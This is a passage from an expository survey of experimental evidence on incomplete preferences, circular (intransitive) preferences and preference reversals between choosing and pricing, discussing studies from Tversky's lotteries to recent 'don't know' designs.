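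Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, call these two sources of gaps imprecise tastes and imprecise beliefs. Two of their gambles show the difference. One pays $2 if a dictionary's word of the day is a verb and $14 otherwise, and the other pays $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise. Someone who goes by average winnings values the gambles equally if the chance of a verb is 5/14, or about 36%. If she thinks the chance could be anything from 30% to 45%, she can't rank them because her beliefs are imprecise. If she learns that the chance is exactly one third, she would choose the first, which averages $10 against $9.67 for the second. A more cautious person, who averages the logarithms of the winnings, would choose the second. Someone who knows the chance but is unsure how cautious to be still can't rank them, because her tastes are imprecise.

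Someone who thinks the preference is vague can use the same scales, treating each as one way of making the preference precise. On every scale, law is above, below or level with music, so they can say that one of these relations holds but it is indeterminate which. Someone who believes in gaps says that none of them holds. The scores are the same on both accounts, so if a person's choices depend only on which scales agree, no one could tell from those choices which account is correct.

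The model may also assume more consistency than real people have. It rules out cycles of strict preference, but *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports incompleteness and violations of transitivity together in its experimental data. Theorists have shown that a model can coherently allow both, but nobody has yet tested such a model in the form that standard theories of risk and uncertainty use.

### Gambles on a dictionary

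Experiments usually pay people according to what they choose, so that they have a reason to choose carefully. This is hard to do when someone answers "I don't know", because they haven't chosen anything. If the experimenter then picks an option at random, people who enjoy a random draw may say they don't know which option they prefer even when they do.

Nielsen and Rigotti found a way around this. They asked 639 people online to compare a series of gambles on the word of the day with each of the two above. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". The researchers estimated each person's tastes from the rankings and ties, leaving out "don't know" answers, and based any bonus on what the estimate implied about gambles they hadn't asked about. Participants therefore had a reason to answer when they knew their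 ranking and to abstain when they didn't. Nielsen and Rigotti don't claim that answering honestly was best for every possible participant, since participants knew few details of the method.

In this part of the experiment, 39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know. Those participants gave that answer in about 3 of their 50 comparisons, and it made up only 2% to 3% of all answers.

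Several checks suggest that participants distinguished gaps in their preferences from ties. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% called the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They mostly called gambles the same when the payouts were similar, and said they didn't know when the payouts were further apart. Of those who used the "don't know" answer, 75% later said they hadn't known which gamble they preferred. "Don't know" answers also took slightly longer than ties.

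In another version, Nielsen and Rigotti replaced some of the payouts with symbols and told 200 new participants that the same symbol always stood for the same amount. When both gambles paid either $14 or an unknown amount x, 93% correctly called them the same. When one gamble paid $14 or x and the other $14 or y, 36% said they didn't know. About half said they didn't know when the payouts were long formulas. A "don't know" answer can therefore also mean that people lack information about the options.

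Uncertainty about the word of the day explains little of the main result. Among people who were certain how likely the word was to be a verb, 36% reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were uncertain. When Nielsen and Rigotti told other participants the exact probability, 37% still reported a gap. They conclude that most gaps came from imprecise tastes. Their results don't rule out that people had definite tastes but didn't know them.

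Participants also compared the same gambles in a forced round, where they had to pick one. When someone had stated a strict preference in the free round, their forced choice contradicted it 14% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti treat these reversals as possible signs that people have gaps in their preferences they haven't noticed. If the reversals are counted as gaps, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences.

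That figure is weak evidence. Each participant stated about 45 strict preferences on average, not counting comparisons of a gamble with itself. If everyone had a complete ranking and slipped at random 14% of the time, more than 99% would reverse at least once. With a slip rate of 5%, about 90% would. The pattern across questions is more informative. The comparisons that produced the most reversals were also the ones where other people most often said they didn't know, with correlations of about 0.8. But people are also more likely to slip at random when they value two options almost equally, and they may say they don't know for the same reason. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't separate hidden gaps in people's rankings from random choice.

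### Two urns

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) in effect turned the small-improvement argument into an experiment. Students at Maastricht University chose between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if a ball of their chosen colour was drawn. Over 21 rows, the first urn's known mixture went from all red to all black, five balls at a time, while the second urn's unknown mixture stayed the same. In each row, students could choose either urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for them.

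Suppose a student betting on red values the two urns equally when the first holds 45 red balls. She must then prefer the first urn when it holds 50 red balls and the second when the first holds 40. Even a small improvement breaks a true tie, so a tie can occur in at most one row. Yet 48% of the students ticked the indifference box in two or more rows, usually consecutive ones. The sample was small. Cettolin and Riedl analysed 35 of the 55 students after excluding those who made plainly inferior choices in the first or last row, though the full sample gave similar results.

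To check whether the students were careless or ignored differences as small as five balls, Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a guaranteed €7.50 for another group. In that group, 90% ticked the box at most once.

A further test raised the prize for the unknown urn to €20. A student might think that her chance with the unknown urn lies anywhere between 33% and 47%. With equal prizes, she can't rank the urns when the known chance is 35%, 40% or 45%. If she values money in proportion to its amount, the larger prize moves that range to between 45% and 60%. The ticks did move upwards, and significantly more students ticked the box at 55% and 60%. The average number of ticks per person also rose, as the model predicts, from 2.1 to 2.6, but this rise was not statistically significant.

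The box also left the choice to a random device, which some people like. Mixing the two urns can also reduce exposure to the unknown one, which would appeal to someone who dislikes uncertainty, even if they have a complete ranking. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) therefore conclude only that the pattern contradicts complete preferences that also satisfy certainty independence, which means that mixing both options with the same sure amount never changes their ranking.

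They ran a second experiment that charged for randomisation, to separate the two explanations. Someone who values the random draw should pay a little for it, while someone who can't rank the urns has no reason to. According to the summary in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), about half of those who randomised repeatedly always refused to pay, and about a third always paid. If half of all participants randomise repeatedly, and half of those do so because they can't rank the urns, then roughly a quarter of all participants can't rank them.

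### Paying to put off a choice

Costa-Gomes and colleagues studied choices between everyday goods in two experiments at the University of St Andrews. Students chose from every possible menu of two or more headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose each time, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each student made a final choice from one randomly picked menu, and one student in four won the chosen headset. A winner who had put off the choice paid £1 in one experiment and 50p in the other. Changing an earlier choice cost several pounds.

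The fee helps to distinguish unranked options from tied ones. A student who ranks two headsets equally loses nothing by taking either, so she has no reason to pay to delay the choice. Yet 35% of those who could defer did so at least once, and on average these students deferred at nearly half the menus.

People also defer for other reasons. In the first experiment they could try the headsets on before the final choice, so some may have deferred to learn more about them. The second experiment removed that opportunity, and deferral was about as common. But 58 students in the first experiment deferred even when the menu had only one headset, with nothing to compare it to. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left these students out of the main analysis and accept that deferral alone can't identify incomplete preferences.

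They therefore asked whether people choose more consistently when they are free not to choose. If being forced to choose between unranked headsets causes contradictions, letting people defer should remove some of those contradictions. Among students who had to choose, 57% made choices that fitted a single ranking, compared with 71% of those who could defer. Part of this difference is automatic, because a person who makes fewer choices has fewer chances to contradict herself. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test. The figures became 57% and 61%, so the difference shrank from 14 percentage points to 4.

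A personality questionnaire gives better support. Among the third of students who described themselves as most indecisive, 47% were consistent when forced to choose and 78% when free to defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. Gaps in preferences would produce this pattern, because only people who have them need the option to defer. But the result may not extend to other kinds of choice, since a third experiment, with money lotteries, found no overall difference in consistency between people forced to choose and people free to defer.

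### A healthier life on less money

In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) asked 2,050 Dutch adults to compare their own lives with imaginary ones that had perfect health and perfect social relations but a lower income.

Someone living on €1,800 a month would first compare her life with a healthier one on €900. If she preferred the healthier life, its income fell to €450 in the next round, and if she preferred her own, it rose to €1,350. Each answer halved the range of incomes at which she could find the two lives equally good, for up to ten rounds. Respondents could also answer "Don't know", which ended the task, and 26% did.

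The choices were hypothetical, so respondents gained nothing by answering carefully. The format also had no separate answer for two equally good lives, so some respondents may have used "Don't know" to report a tie. But ties can't explain most of these answers. By the fourth round, 18% of respondents had already stopped, when the range for a person on €1,800 was still €225 wide. An offer would rarely land on the exact point of indifference so early.

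Respondents spent longer on rounds that ended in "Don't know", which suggests they were thinking about the comparison. People in worse health gave this answer more often, perhaps because a life in perfect health was further from their own. But people who found the questions unclear also gave it more often, so some of the 26% were probably confused. Burone and Decancq take no position on whether the answers reflect difficult trade-offs, preferences still being formed, or values that can't be compared.

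These gaps matter when directing help to the worst-off. A person who stops early leaves a wide range of incomes that might be equivalent to her present life. Burone and Decancq ranked respondents once by the bottom of their ranges and once by the top. Fewer than half of those in the lowest tenth of the first ranking were also in the lowest tenth of the second.

### Interpreting "I don't know"

The share of people who report gaps in their rankings depends heavily on how researchers ask. Nielsen and Rigotti compare their 39% with earlier work. In experiments from the 1980s, about 10% of participants were undecided when the experimenter chose for anyone who said "I do not know". In a 2015 study, participants could mark any row in a list of prices where they were unsure, and 87% marked at least one. The share also rises with the number of comparisons people face, so it is a poor measure of how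 much of any one person's ranking is missing.

If people can also answer that two options are tied, "I don't know" is good evidence that they don't regard the options as equal. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) discusses people who had to allocate a kidney either to a patient with one dependent who would live ten more years, or to one with no dependents who would live twenty. A person might find the patients equally deserving, or might feel strongly pulled both ways. Distinguishing these responses is useful because a rule for allocating kidneys can be flexible where people see a tie, while a conflict indicates that the decision is morally difficult. A forced choice records both as if they were firm judgements.

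The would-be lawyer would say "I don't know" whether she had a ranking she hadn't discovered, a vague preference, or no ranking at all. Giving her more information and time would help to tell these apart. If her answer settled without any new facts, she might have discovered a ranking or just formed one. In the headset experiments, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu among people who were forced to choose, although they learned nothing new about the headsets. If the would-be lawyer remained undecided, and small improvements to either career made no difference, she would more likely have a vague preference or no ranking.

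A confident answer also doesn't show that the subject had ranked the options. Nielsen and Rigotti point out that people may fill gaps in their preferences with rules of thumb, such as always taking the gamble with the higher guaranteed payout, and may then never feel undecided. A test that forces a choice, as many tests of language models do, hides even gaps the subject could have reported. Nielsen and Rigotti think forced choices still approximate people's tastes fairly well for simple gambles, where reported gaps are rare. They expect more inconsistency when the options are more complex. In the version of their experiment with hidden payouts and formulas, the share of people who reported at least one gap rose from 39% to 76%.

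## Whether preferences run in circles

Preferences that run in a circle violate transitivity, though gaps in preferences do not. Ines's preferences ran in a circle when she compared each pair of jobs by whichever difference struck her most. Whether a rational person could have circular preferences is a separate question from whether anyone does. Psychologists have studied the second question, mostly with variations on an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969.

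### Tversky's lotteries

Tversky used five lotteries, each of which paid either a prize or nothing:

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each step down the list raises the chance of winning by one twenty-fourth, or about 4 percentage points, and lowers the prize by 25 cents. Tversky drew the chances as slices of a wheel, where a difference of one twenty-fourth is easy to overlook. He expected some people to ignore it when comparing neighbouring lotteries and choose the one with the larger prize. The difference between a and e is about 17 percentage points, which is hard to ignore, so he expected the same people to choose e over a.

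*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes the rule Tversky had in mind, which he called a lexicographic semiorder. The chooser compares the chances of winning first. If they differ by more than some threshold, she takes the better chance, and otherwise she takes the larger prize. Suppose her threshold is 2/24. She takes a over b and b over d for the larger prize, because those chances differ by only 1/24 and 2/24. But the chances of a and d differ by 3/24, so she takes d over a, and her preferences form a circle.

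Eighteen students attended a first session, where they chose three times between each pair of neighbours and three times between a and e. Tversky invited back the eight who mostly chose the larger prize between neighbours but the better chance of winning between a and e. Over five weekly sessions, these eight faced each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with other choices mixed in to keep them from remembering their earlier answers. After each session they played one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

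One of the eight students chose a over b 15 times out of 20, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but a over e only 3 times. Tversky reported statistically significant circles in the majority choices of five of the eight. That proportion greatly overstates how common circles are, because he had picked these students after their first answers suggested they might show them. Five of the original 18 is a fairer estimate, if we assume that none of the ten he sent away would have shown a circle.

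### Slips and changes of mind

The student who chose a over b 15 times chose b the other 5 times. People often answer the same question differently when asked again, which makes transitivity hard to test. If someone's choices form a circle but were made at different times, she may have made a mistake on one of them or changed her mind in between.

Mistakes alone produce some circular choices. Suppose Ines firmly ranks A above B and B above C, but picks the wrong option one time in ten. If she makes each of the three comparisons once, her choices will form a circle 9% of the time. In 8.1% of cases she errs only when comparing A with C, and in 0.9% she gets that comparison right but errs on the other two.

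Some researchers have measured how intransitive people's choices are by counting the circles in them, but the count can mislead. Someone might prefer the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If she prefers 0 to 2, her preferences contain one circle of three numbers. If she instead prefers 0 to 101, they contain 100 such circles, although in both cases reversing one preference would restore the order.

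### Three conditions on choice probabilities

Researchers therefore usually state transitivity in terms of probabilities. Let p(A, B) be the probability that someone chooses A when she must pick either A or B, so p(B, A) = 1 − p(A, B).

Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity. This requires that if a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time. Under this condition, a person's majority choices cannot form a circle.

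Strong stochastic transitivity requires that when p(A, B) and p(B, C), the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C, are both at least one half, p(A, C) is at least as large as either. Standard single-scale noise models, such as Thurstone and Bradley–Terry, imply this condition. They give each option a fixed score and attribute inconsistent choices to random noise, and the probability of choosing A over C rises with A's lead in score. That lead is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. Neither of those leads is negative when both probabilities are at least one half, so their sum is at least as large as either.

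The triangle inequality is p(A, B) + p(B, C) − p(A, C) ≤ 1 for any options A, B and C, where p(A, B) is the probability of choosing A over B. It follows from a mixture of orderings, in which a person always chooses by some transitive ranking but the ranking varies between occasions. If she ranks A above B and B above C, she must rank A above C. So whenever she ranks C above A, she must also rank B above A or C above B, which means p(C, A) can't be larger than p(B, A) + p(C, B). Replacing p(C, A) with 1 − p(A, C), and the other two terms likewise, gives the inequality.

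Suppose someone holds the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, with the best option first. She chooses A over B under the first and third rankings, B over C under the first and second, and C over A under the second and third. She therefore makes each of these choices with probability 2/3, so her majority choices run in a circle even though each ranking is transitive. She fails the weak condition but satisfies the triangle inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

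*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example of how this could happen. A professor lets her student offer two meeting places and chooses whichever is nearer to the room where she has just taught. On Mondays she teaches beside the alumni centre, on Wednesdays beside the library, and on Fridays across the street from the coffee shop. She always ranks the three places by distance, but the distances change with the day, and over a term her choices form a circle. The circle arises in the same way as the hiring committee's, with one person's rankings on three different days in place of three voters' rankings.

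Now suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.55 for A over C. The weak condition holds because all three are above 1/2. The triangle inequality also holds, because 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.55 = 0.75, which is between 0 and 1. But the strong condition fails because 0.55 is less than 0.7. The Bradley–Terry model would predict from the first two probabilities that A beats C about 78% of the time. A mixture of orderings can match all three probabilities exactly, for example ABC 30% of the time, BCA 30%, ACB 25% and CAB 15%.

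Someone can therefore fail the strong condition without having circular preferences. Her choices show only that a standard single-scale model doesn't fit. In an old example, a traveller is equally likely to choose Paris or Rome. She always takes Rome with an extra dollar over Rome without it, but the dollar doesn't help her decide between Rome and Paris, so the probability that she chooses Rome with the dollar over Paris is still 1/2. The strong condition would require it to be 1. This is the small-improvement argument with probabilities in place of preferences.

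A third set of numbers, also from Regenwetter and colleagues, satisfies the weak condition but violates the triangle inequality. Another professor chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time. If he always chose by some transitive ranking, he would pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

| p(A, B), p(B, C), p(A, C) | Weak condition | Triangle inequality | Strong condition |
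|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | fails | holds | fails |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 | holds | holds | fails |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | holds | fails | fails |

### The case against Tversky's circles

In 1985 the psychologists Iverson and Falmagne showed that Tversky had compared his test statistic with the wrong distribution. After correcting this, they found a significant violation of the weak condition in only one of the eight students. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction. According to Ranyard and colleagues, later and more accurate methods raise the number of violations to three of the eight students.

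Regenwetter and colleagues objected to the weak condition because someone like the first professor can fail it without ever having a circular preference. They tested the triangle inequality instead. For up to five options, the probabilities satisfy every triangle inequality if and only if some mixture of strict rankings could have produced them, so testing the inequalities tests the whole mixture model.

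Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one of the inequalities. But 20 choices per pair give only a rough estimate of a probability, and chance could easily explain most of these students' violations. One student's violations were clearly significant, and another's were borderline. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 sets of choices that other researchers had pooled across many participants. They found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce.

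They then repeated the experiment with 18 undergraduates, this time without screening anyone out. The students chose among Tversky's lotteries with prizes adjusted for inflation ($22.40 to $28), a second set that all had average winnings of $8.80, and a third set with prizes such as sandwiches, coffees and film rentals. Each student made 818 choices. Only one student significantly violated the triangle inequalities, and only in the two cash sets. The test could have detected many kinds of violation. In simulations with 1,000 randomly chosen patterns that no mixture of rankings could produce, it rejected the mixture model 77% of the time.

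Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that "unambiguous evidence is currently lacking" for intransitive preferences. They did not claim to have shown that preferences are transitive, and they accepted that a mixture including circular preferences might fit the same choices. They also criticised the forced choice used in nearly all these experiments, because people whose preferences have a tie or a gap may pick almost at random. When several choice probabilities are close to 1/2, the majority choices in a small sample often form a circle by chance.

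### Birnbaum's two people

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the weak condition is a poor test but argued that the triangle inequality has the same fault. Suppose two people each compare A with B, B with C and A with C once in each of 100 sessions:

| Choices within one session | Sessions, first person | Sessions, second person |
|---|---|---|
| ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
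| ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| circle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| reverse circle: B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |

Both people choose A over B, B over C and C over A about two-thirds of the time, and both satisfy the triangle inequality. Yet the first person's choices are transitive in every session and the second person's in none. We can tell them apart only by looking at which choices each person made in the same session. Nobody can check this for Tversky's students, because the records of which choices each student made in the same session no longer exist.

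Birnbaum also doubted the new statistical test's assumption that each choice is independent of the others and that the probabilities stay the same throughout. In the data from the 18 undergraduates, he compared each round of choices with every other round. For 15 of the students, rounds further apart tended to be less alike, as they would be if preferences drifted over time. Regenwetter and others disputed this analysis in 2013, and Birnbaum defended it.

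In his alternative, the true-and-error model, a person has one set of true preferences during a session, which may be circular, and occasionally slips when reporting them. The experimenter measures how often she slips by asking each question twice in every session. Her two answers differ when she slips on exactly one of them, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e) if she slips on each with probability e. If her answers differ 18% of the time, e is 10%.

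Once the experimenter knows the slip rates, repeated circles help distinguish circular preferences from slips. Suppose e is 10% for all three questions. Someone whose true preferences are circular will give the same circle twice in one session if she avoids slipping on all six answers, which happens 53% of the time. Someone who truly ranks A above B above C will do this less than 1% of the time, because she must slip on A against C both times and on nothing else. By fitting the model to a person's answers, Birnbaum estimates how often she holds each of the eight possible sets of preferences among three options. If she is transitive, she never holds either of the two circular sets.

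The model can also explain the second professor's choices differently. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, points out that someone with one fixed ranking who makes mistakes 10% of the time on the first two questions and 30% of the time on the third would produce the same probabilities, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. So a person can violate the triangle inequality without having any circular preferences, and can satisfy it even if all her preferences are circular.

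The model's weakness is that it counts every reversal within a session as an error, even if a person really changed her mind between the first time she was asked and the second. Birnbaum reports that when he and a colleague simulated people who broke this assumption, the method still correctly separated transitive from intransitive preferences.

Birnbaum disagreed with Regenwetter about method but came close to his conclusion about Tversky's lotteries. In an earlier study of 327 people, Birnbaum and Gutierrez had estimated that about 1% had truly circular preferences among three of the lotteries. Of the 183 most consistent participants, 77% followed the same transitive ranking and another 9% followed its reverse. Birnbaum did single out one of the 18 undergraduates, who chose in a circle among four lotteries in 12 of the 20 rounds. This student followed the pattern Tversky had predicted,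 choosing the larger prize between neighbouring lotteries and the better chance of winning between the two furthest apart. Birnbaum thought this might still be an accident, since the five lotteries contained five sets of four in which a circle could appear.

### Evidence that some people have them

Tversky also proposed a second rule, in which the chooser weighs the difference in prize against the difference in chance without ignoring either. In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020) turned this rule into a simple formula for his lotteries. If two lotteries are d steps apart on the list, the strength of the chooser's preference for the larger prize is a₀ + a₁d, where a₀ and a₁ are numbers fitted to each person. At a strength of zero, the chooser is equally likely to pick either lottery. As the strength increases above zero, the probability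 of picking the one with the larger prize gets closer to 1.

For the student described earlier, the fitted strength is 2.52 − 0.98d. With this strength, the formula predicts that the student will choose the larger prize 82%, 64%, 40% and 20% of the time for lotteries one, two, three and four steps apart. The student actually chose it 81%, 65%, 43% and 15% of the time. The preference switches from the larger prize to the better chance of winning between two steps and three, which produces a circle. There would be no circle if the strength had the same sign at every distance.

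Across Tversky's experiment and six replications, Ranyard and colleagues found that a model with circular preferences fitted best for about a third of participants. In about a third of those cases a transitive model also fitted well, so the evidence was clear for roughly a fifth of participants. Their 2024 paper used stricter comparisons on five of the studies. Three of these, with 77 participants in total, hadn't screened anyone out. For 19 of the 77, about a quarter, the best-supported model broke both the weak condition and the triangle inequality. The results varied a lot between studies, from 11 out of 30 in one and 8 out of 29 in another to none of the 18 in Regenwetter's.

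These circles were also fairly predictable. Ranyard and colleagues used people's answers in one set of choices to predict who would choose in circles in another. They found strong evidence of circles for 20 of the 29 people they had picked out, and for only 5 of the other 31. Chance fluctuations in a few answers would not produce such a difference. In Regenwetter's study, however, the prediction succeeded for only two of six people.

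Birnbaum's criticism still applies in part, because this work relies on how often people chose each lottery, not on which choices they made together. But when a person breaks both conditions on the same three lotteries, their choices are much harder to reconcile with transitive preferences. One of Tversky's students chose a over d 12 times out of 20 (60%), d over e all 20 times (100%), and e over a 15 times (75%). A transitive ranking can include at most two of these three preferences, so if the student's preferences were always transitive, the percentages could add up to no more than 200%. They add up to 235%, so if these percentages are accurate, the student must have held all three preferences together at least 35% of the time.

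Changes of mind can't explain this, as long as the three questions came up at similar times, because any transitive ranking the student might have held fits at most two of the three choices in the circle. Slips can't explain it either, if they are equally likely in both directions, because they pull each percentage towards 50% and so make a circle look weaker than it is. Luck remains possible with 20 choices per pair, but this is the one student whose violations Regenwetter and colleagues found clearly significant.

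### Where the circles appear

Researchers still disagree about what causes these circles. Birnbaum suspects that people treat slightly different chances as equal because the wheel slices that show them look identical. But Ranyard found circles in a 1977 experiment that gave the chances as numbers.

Birnbaum also has evidence against the idea that people compare gambles one feature at a time. He and Gutierrez offered people a choice between a gamble that paid $4.25 with a 5% chance and $3.25 otherwise, and one that paid $7.25 with a 5% chance and $1.25 otherwise. They estimated that 95% of people preferred the first gamble, but that only 7% did when the larger prize in each gamble had a 95% chance. Someone who compared the gambles one feature at a time would ignore the chance because it is the same in both, so her preference would not change. This result counts against Tversky's threshold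 rule and a general version of the weighing rule, although Ranyard and colleagues designed their formula only for Tversky's lotteries.

Circles also appear with gambles of another kind, which Butler and Pogrebna designed in 2018. Each gamble has three equally likely prizes, in pounds:

| Gamble | Prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 15, 15, 3 | 11 |
| Y | 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
| Z | 27, 5, 5 | 12.33 |

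If the gambles are played separately, X pays more than Y two-thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two-thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five-ninths of the time. Anyone who picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a circle, taking X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Someone who gives extra weight to large differences, perhaps because she would regret missing the £27, may choose in the opposite circle. Birnbaum reanalysed the answers of Butler and Pogrebna's 100 participants and estimated that 11% of the sets of preferences formed the first circle and 18% the second.

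Those figures could mean that a few people always had circular preferences or that many people sometimes did. To find out, Birnbaum gave 22 people the same kind of gambles in 30 sessions, asking each question twice per session. Seven of them showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen showed signs that their true preferences had changed during the study. For 21 of the 22, answers differed more often between sessions further apart.

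Most people in these experiments therefore seem to have transitive preferences, though they sometimes slip or change their minds. A minority have circular preferences in some tasks. For Tversky's lotteries, estimates of this minority range from about 1% to about a quarter of people, depending on the sample and the test. The figure of seven out of 22 comes from a small group and includes people whose preferences were circular only some of the time.

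Researchers designed both kinds of gamble to produce circles, so the rate in everyday choices is probably lower, though nobody has measured it with comparable care. There is less evidence about choices that don't involve money. Tversky ran a second experiment with imaginary job applicants, but he asked each question only three times, too few for the later statistical tests. In a study of birds, Regenwetter and colleagues found significant violations of the triangle inequalities in four of the 12.

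## Whether preferences exist before the question is asked

The experiments on circular preferences mostly asked people which of two things they would rather have. Ines's preferences can lack an order in a third way, which appears only when someone asks about them in two different ways. Suppose the orchestra pays £28,000 a year and the accountancy firm £40,000. When a friend asks which job she would take, she says the orchestra. The friend then asks what salary would make the firm's job exactly as good as the orchestra's, and she says £36,000. The firm already offers more than that, so by her second answer she should prefer accountancy.

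### The same pair, the same ranking

If Ines has a ranking of two outcomes, it should not depend on how anyone describes them or asks her about them. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* splits this requirement, called invariance, into two parts. Description invariance means that equivalent descriptions of the outcomes produce the same ranking. Procedure invariance means that equivalent ways of asking, such as having her choose between the outcomes or put a price on each, do too.

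Weights satisfy both parts. We can find the heavier of two stones by putting them in opposite pans of a balance or by weighing each separately on a scale, and we get the same order either way. Invariance still allows answers to change when the question conveys new information, as the offer of cocaine did for the man visiting his friend.

Under procedure invariance, a person who says that a bet is worth $5 to her must be indifferent between the bet and $5. She must also prefer the bet to any smaller sum, and any larger sum to the bet.

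### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tried to get people to break this rule. They suspected that people look mainly at the chance of winning when they choose between bets, and mainly at the prize when they price one, so they paired safe bets with long shots. One safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot paired with it gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average winnings are almost the same, at $3.95 and $3.94.

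In the first experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time.

Two more experiments changed the conditions. In the second, students named the most they would pay for each bet, which made them less generous to the long shots. In the third, 14 students played for real money after long individual instructions, and answered every question three times. The last two columns give each kind of reversal as a share of all pairs:

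| Experiment | Students | Price asked for | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 173 | selling, imaginary | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Second | 66 | buying, imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Third | 14 | selling, real money | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Reporting mistakes don't explain this lopsided pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each student has one true ranking but sometimes misreports it, with one error rate for choosing and another for pricing. No pair of error rates could reproduce the results of any of the three experiments. Indifference doesn't explain the pattern either, because students who reversed their preferences had rated their original choices as strong preferences just as often as consistent students had.

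The two researchers repeated the study at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. For one pair of bets, gamblers chose each bet about equally often, but 88% priced the long shot higher, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet. A gambler's choice was therefore almost no help in predicting which bet he would price higher.

Economists took this as a threat. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 ways the result might be irrelevant to economics. One was that the experimenters were psychologists, which might make participants behave oddly. Grether and Plott then ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They paid real money, let participants say they were indifferent, checked for bargaining tactics and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted.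 Another economist, Robert Reilly, later put the cash on the desk in front of each participant, which lowered the rate of reversals somewhat but did not eliminate them.

### Circles or mismatched answers

A preference reversal could come from circular preferences. Suppose a man chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. If his prices satisfy procedure invariance, he is indifferent between each bet and its price. His preferences are then circular, because he ranks the safe bet above the long shot, the long shot level with $6, $6 above $4, and $4 level with the safe bet. If his preferences are transitive, his prices must violate procedure invariance.

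In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to tell which had happened. They offered people a sum between their two prices, here $5, and asked them to choose between it and each bet. If the man takes the long shot over $5, and $5 over the safe bet, his choices alone form a cycle, because he also chose the safe bet over the long shot. If he takes $5 over the long shot, he contradicts his own price of $6 for it, and if he takes the safe bet over $5, he contradicts his price of $4.

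Slovic reports that only 10% of the reversals were circular preferences. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, and in nearly two-thirds of all reversals, people priced the long shot above an amount they would choose over it. The term "overpricing" means only that the price and the choice disagree, not that the choice was right and the price wrong.

The main explanation is that people give more weight to whatever is in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so people setting a price start from the prize and adjust it downwards for the risk, usually by too little. If that is right, reversals should become rarer when the prizes aren't money. With prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, the rate fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without risk. When people chose between $1,600 in 18 months and $2,500 in five years, 74% took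 the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash value on the later one.

Ines's friend used a method that psychologists call matching, in which the subject adjusts one feature until two options are equally good. Matching produces even larger discrepancies. Tversky, Slovic and Shmuel Sattath described two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people had to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Cailloux and Destercke report a similar gap for a polluted beach, where 48% of people chose a full clean-up over a cheaper partial one, but only 12% favoured it by matching.

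In both cases, choosing favoured the option that was better on the more important feature. This is easy to justify because saving lives is a good reason to pick a programme, and people can choose without working out how many dollars a life is worth. Matching requires that calculation. The same difference would explain Ines's answers if she cares most about the work itself.

### Saved or dead

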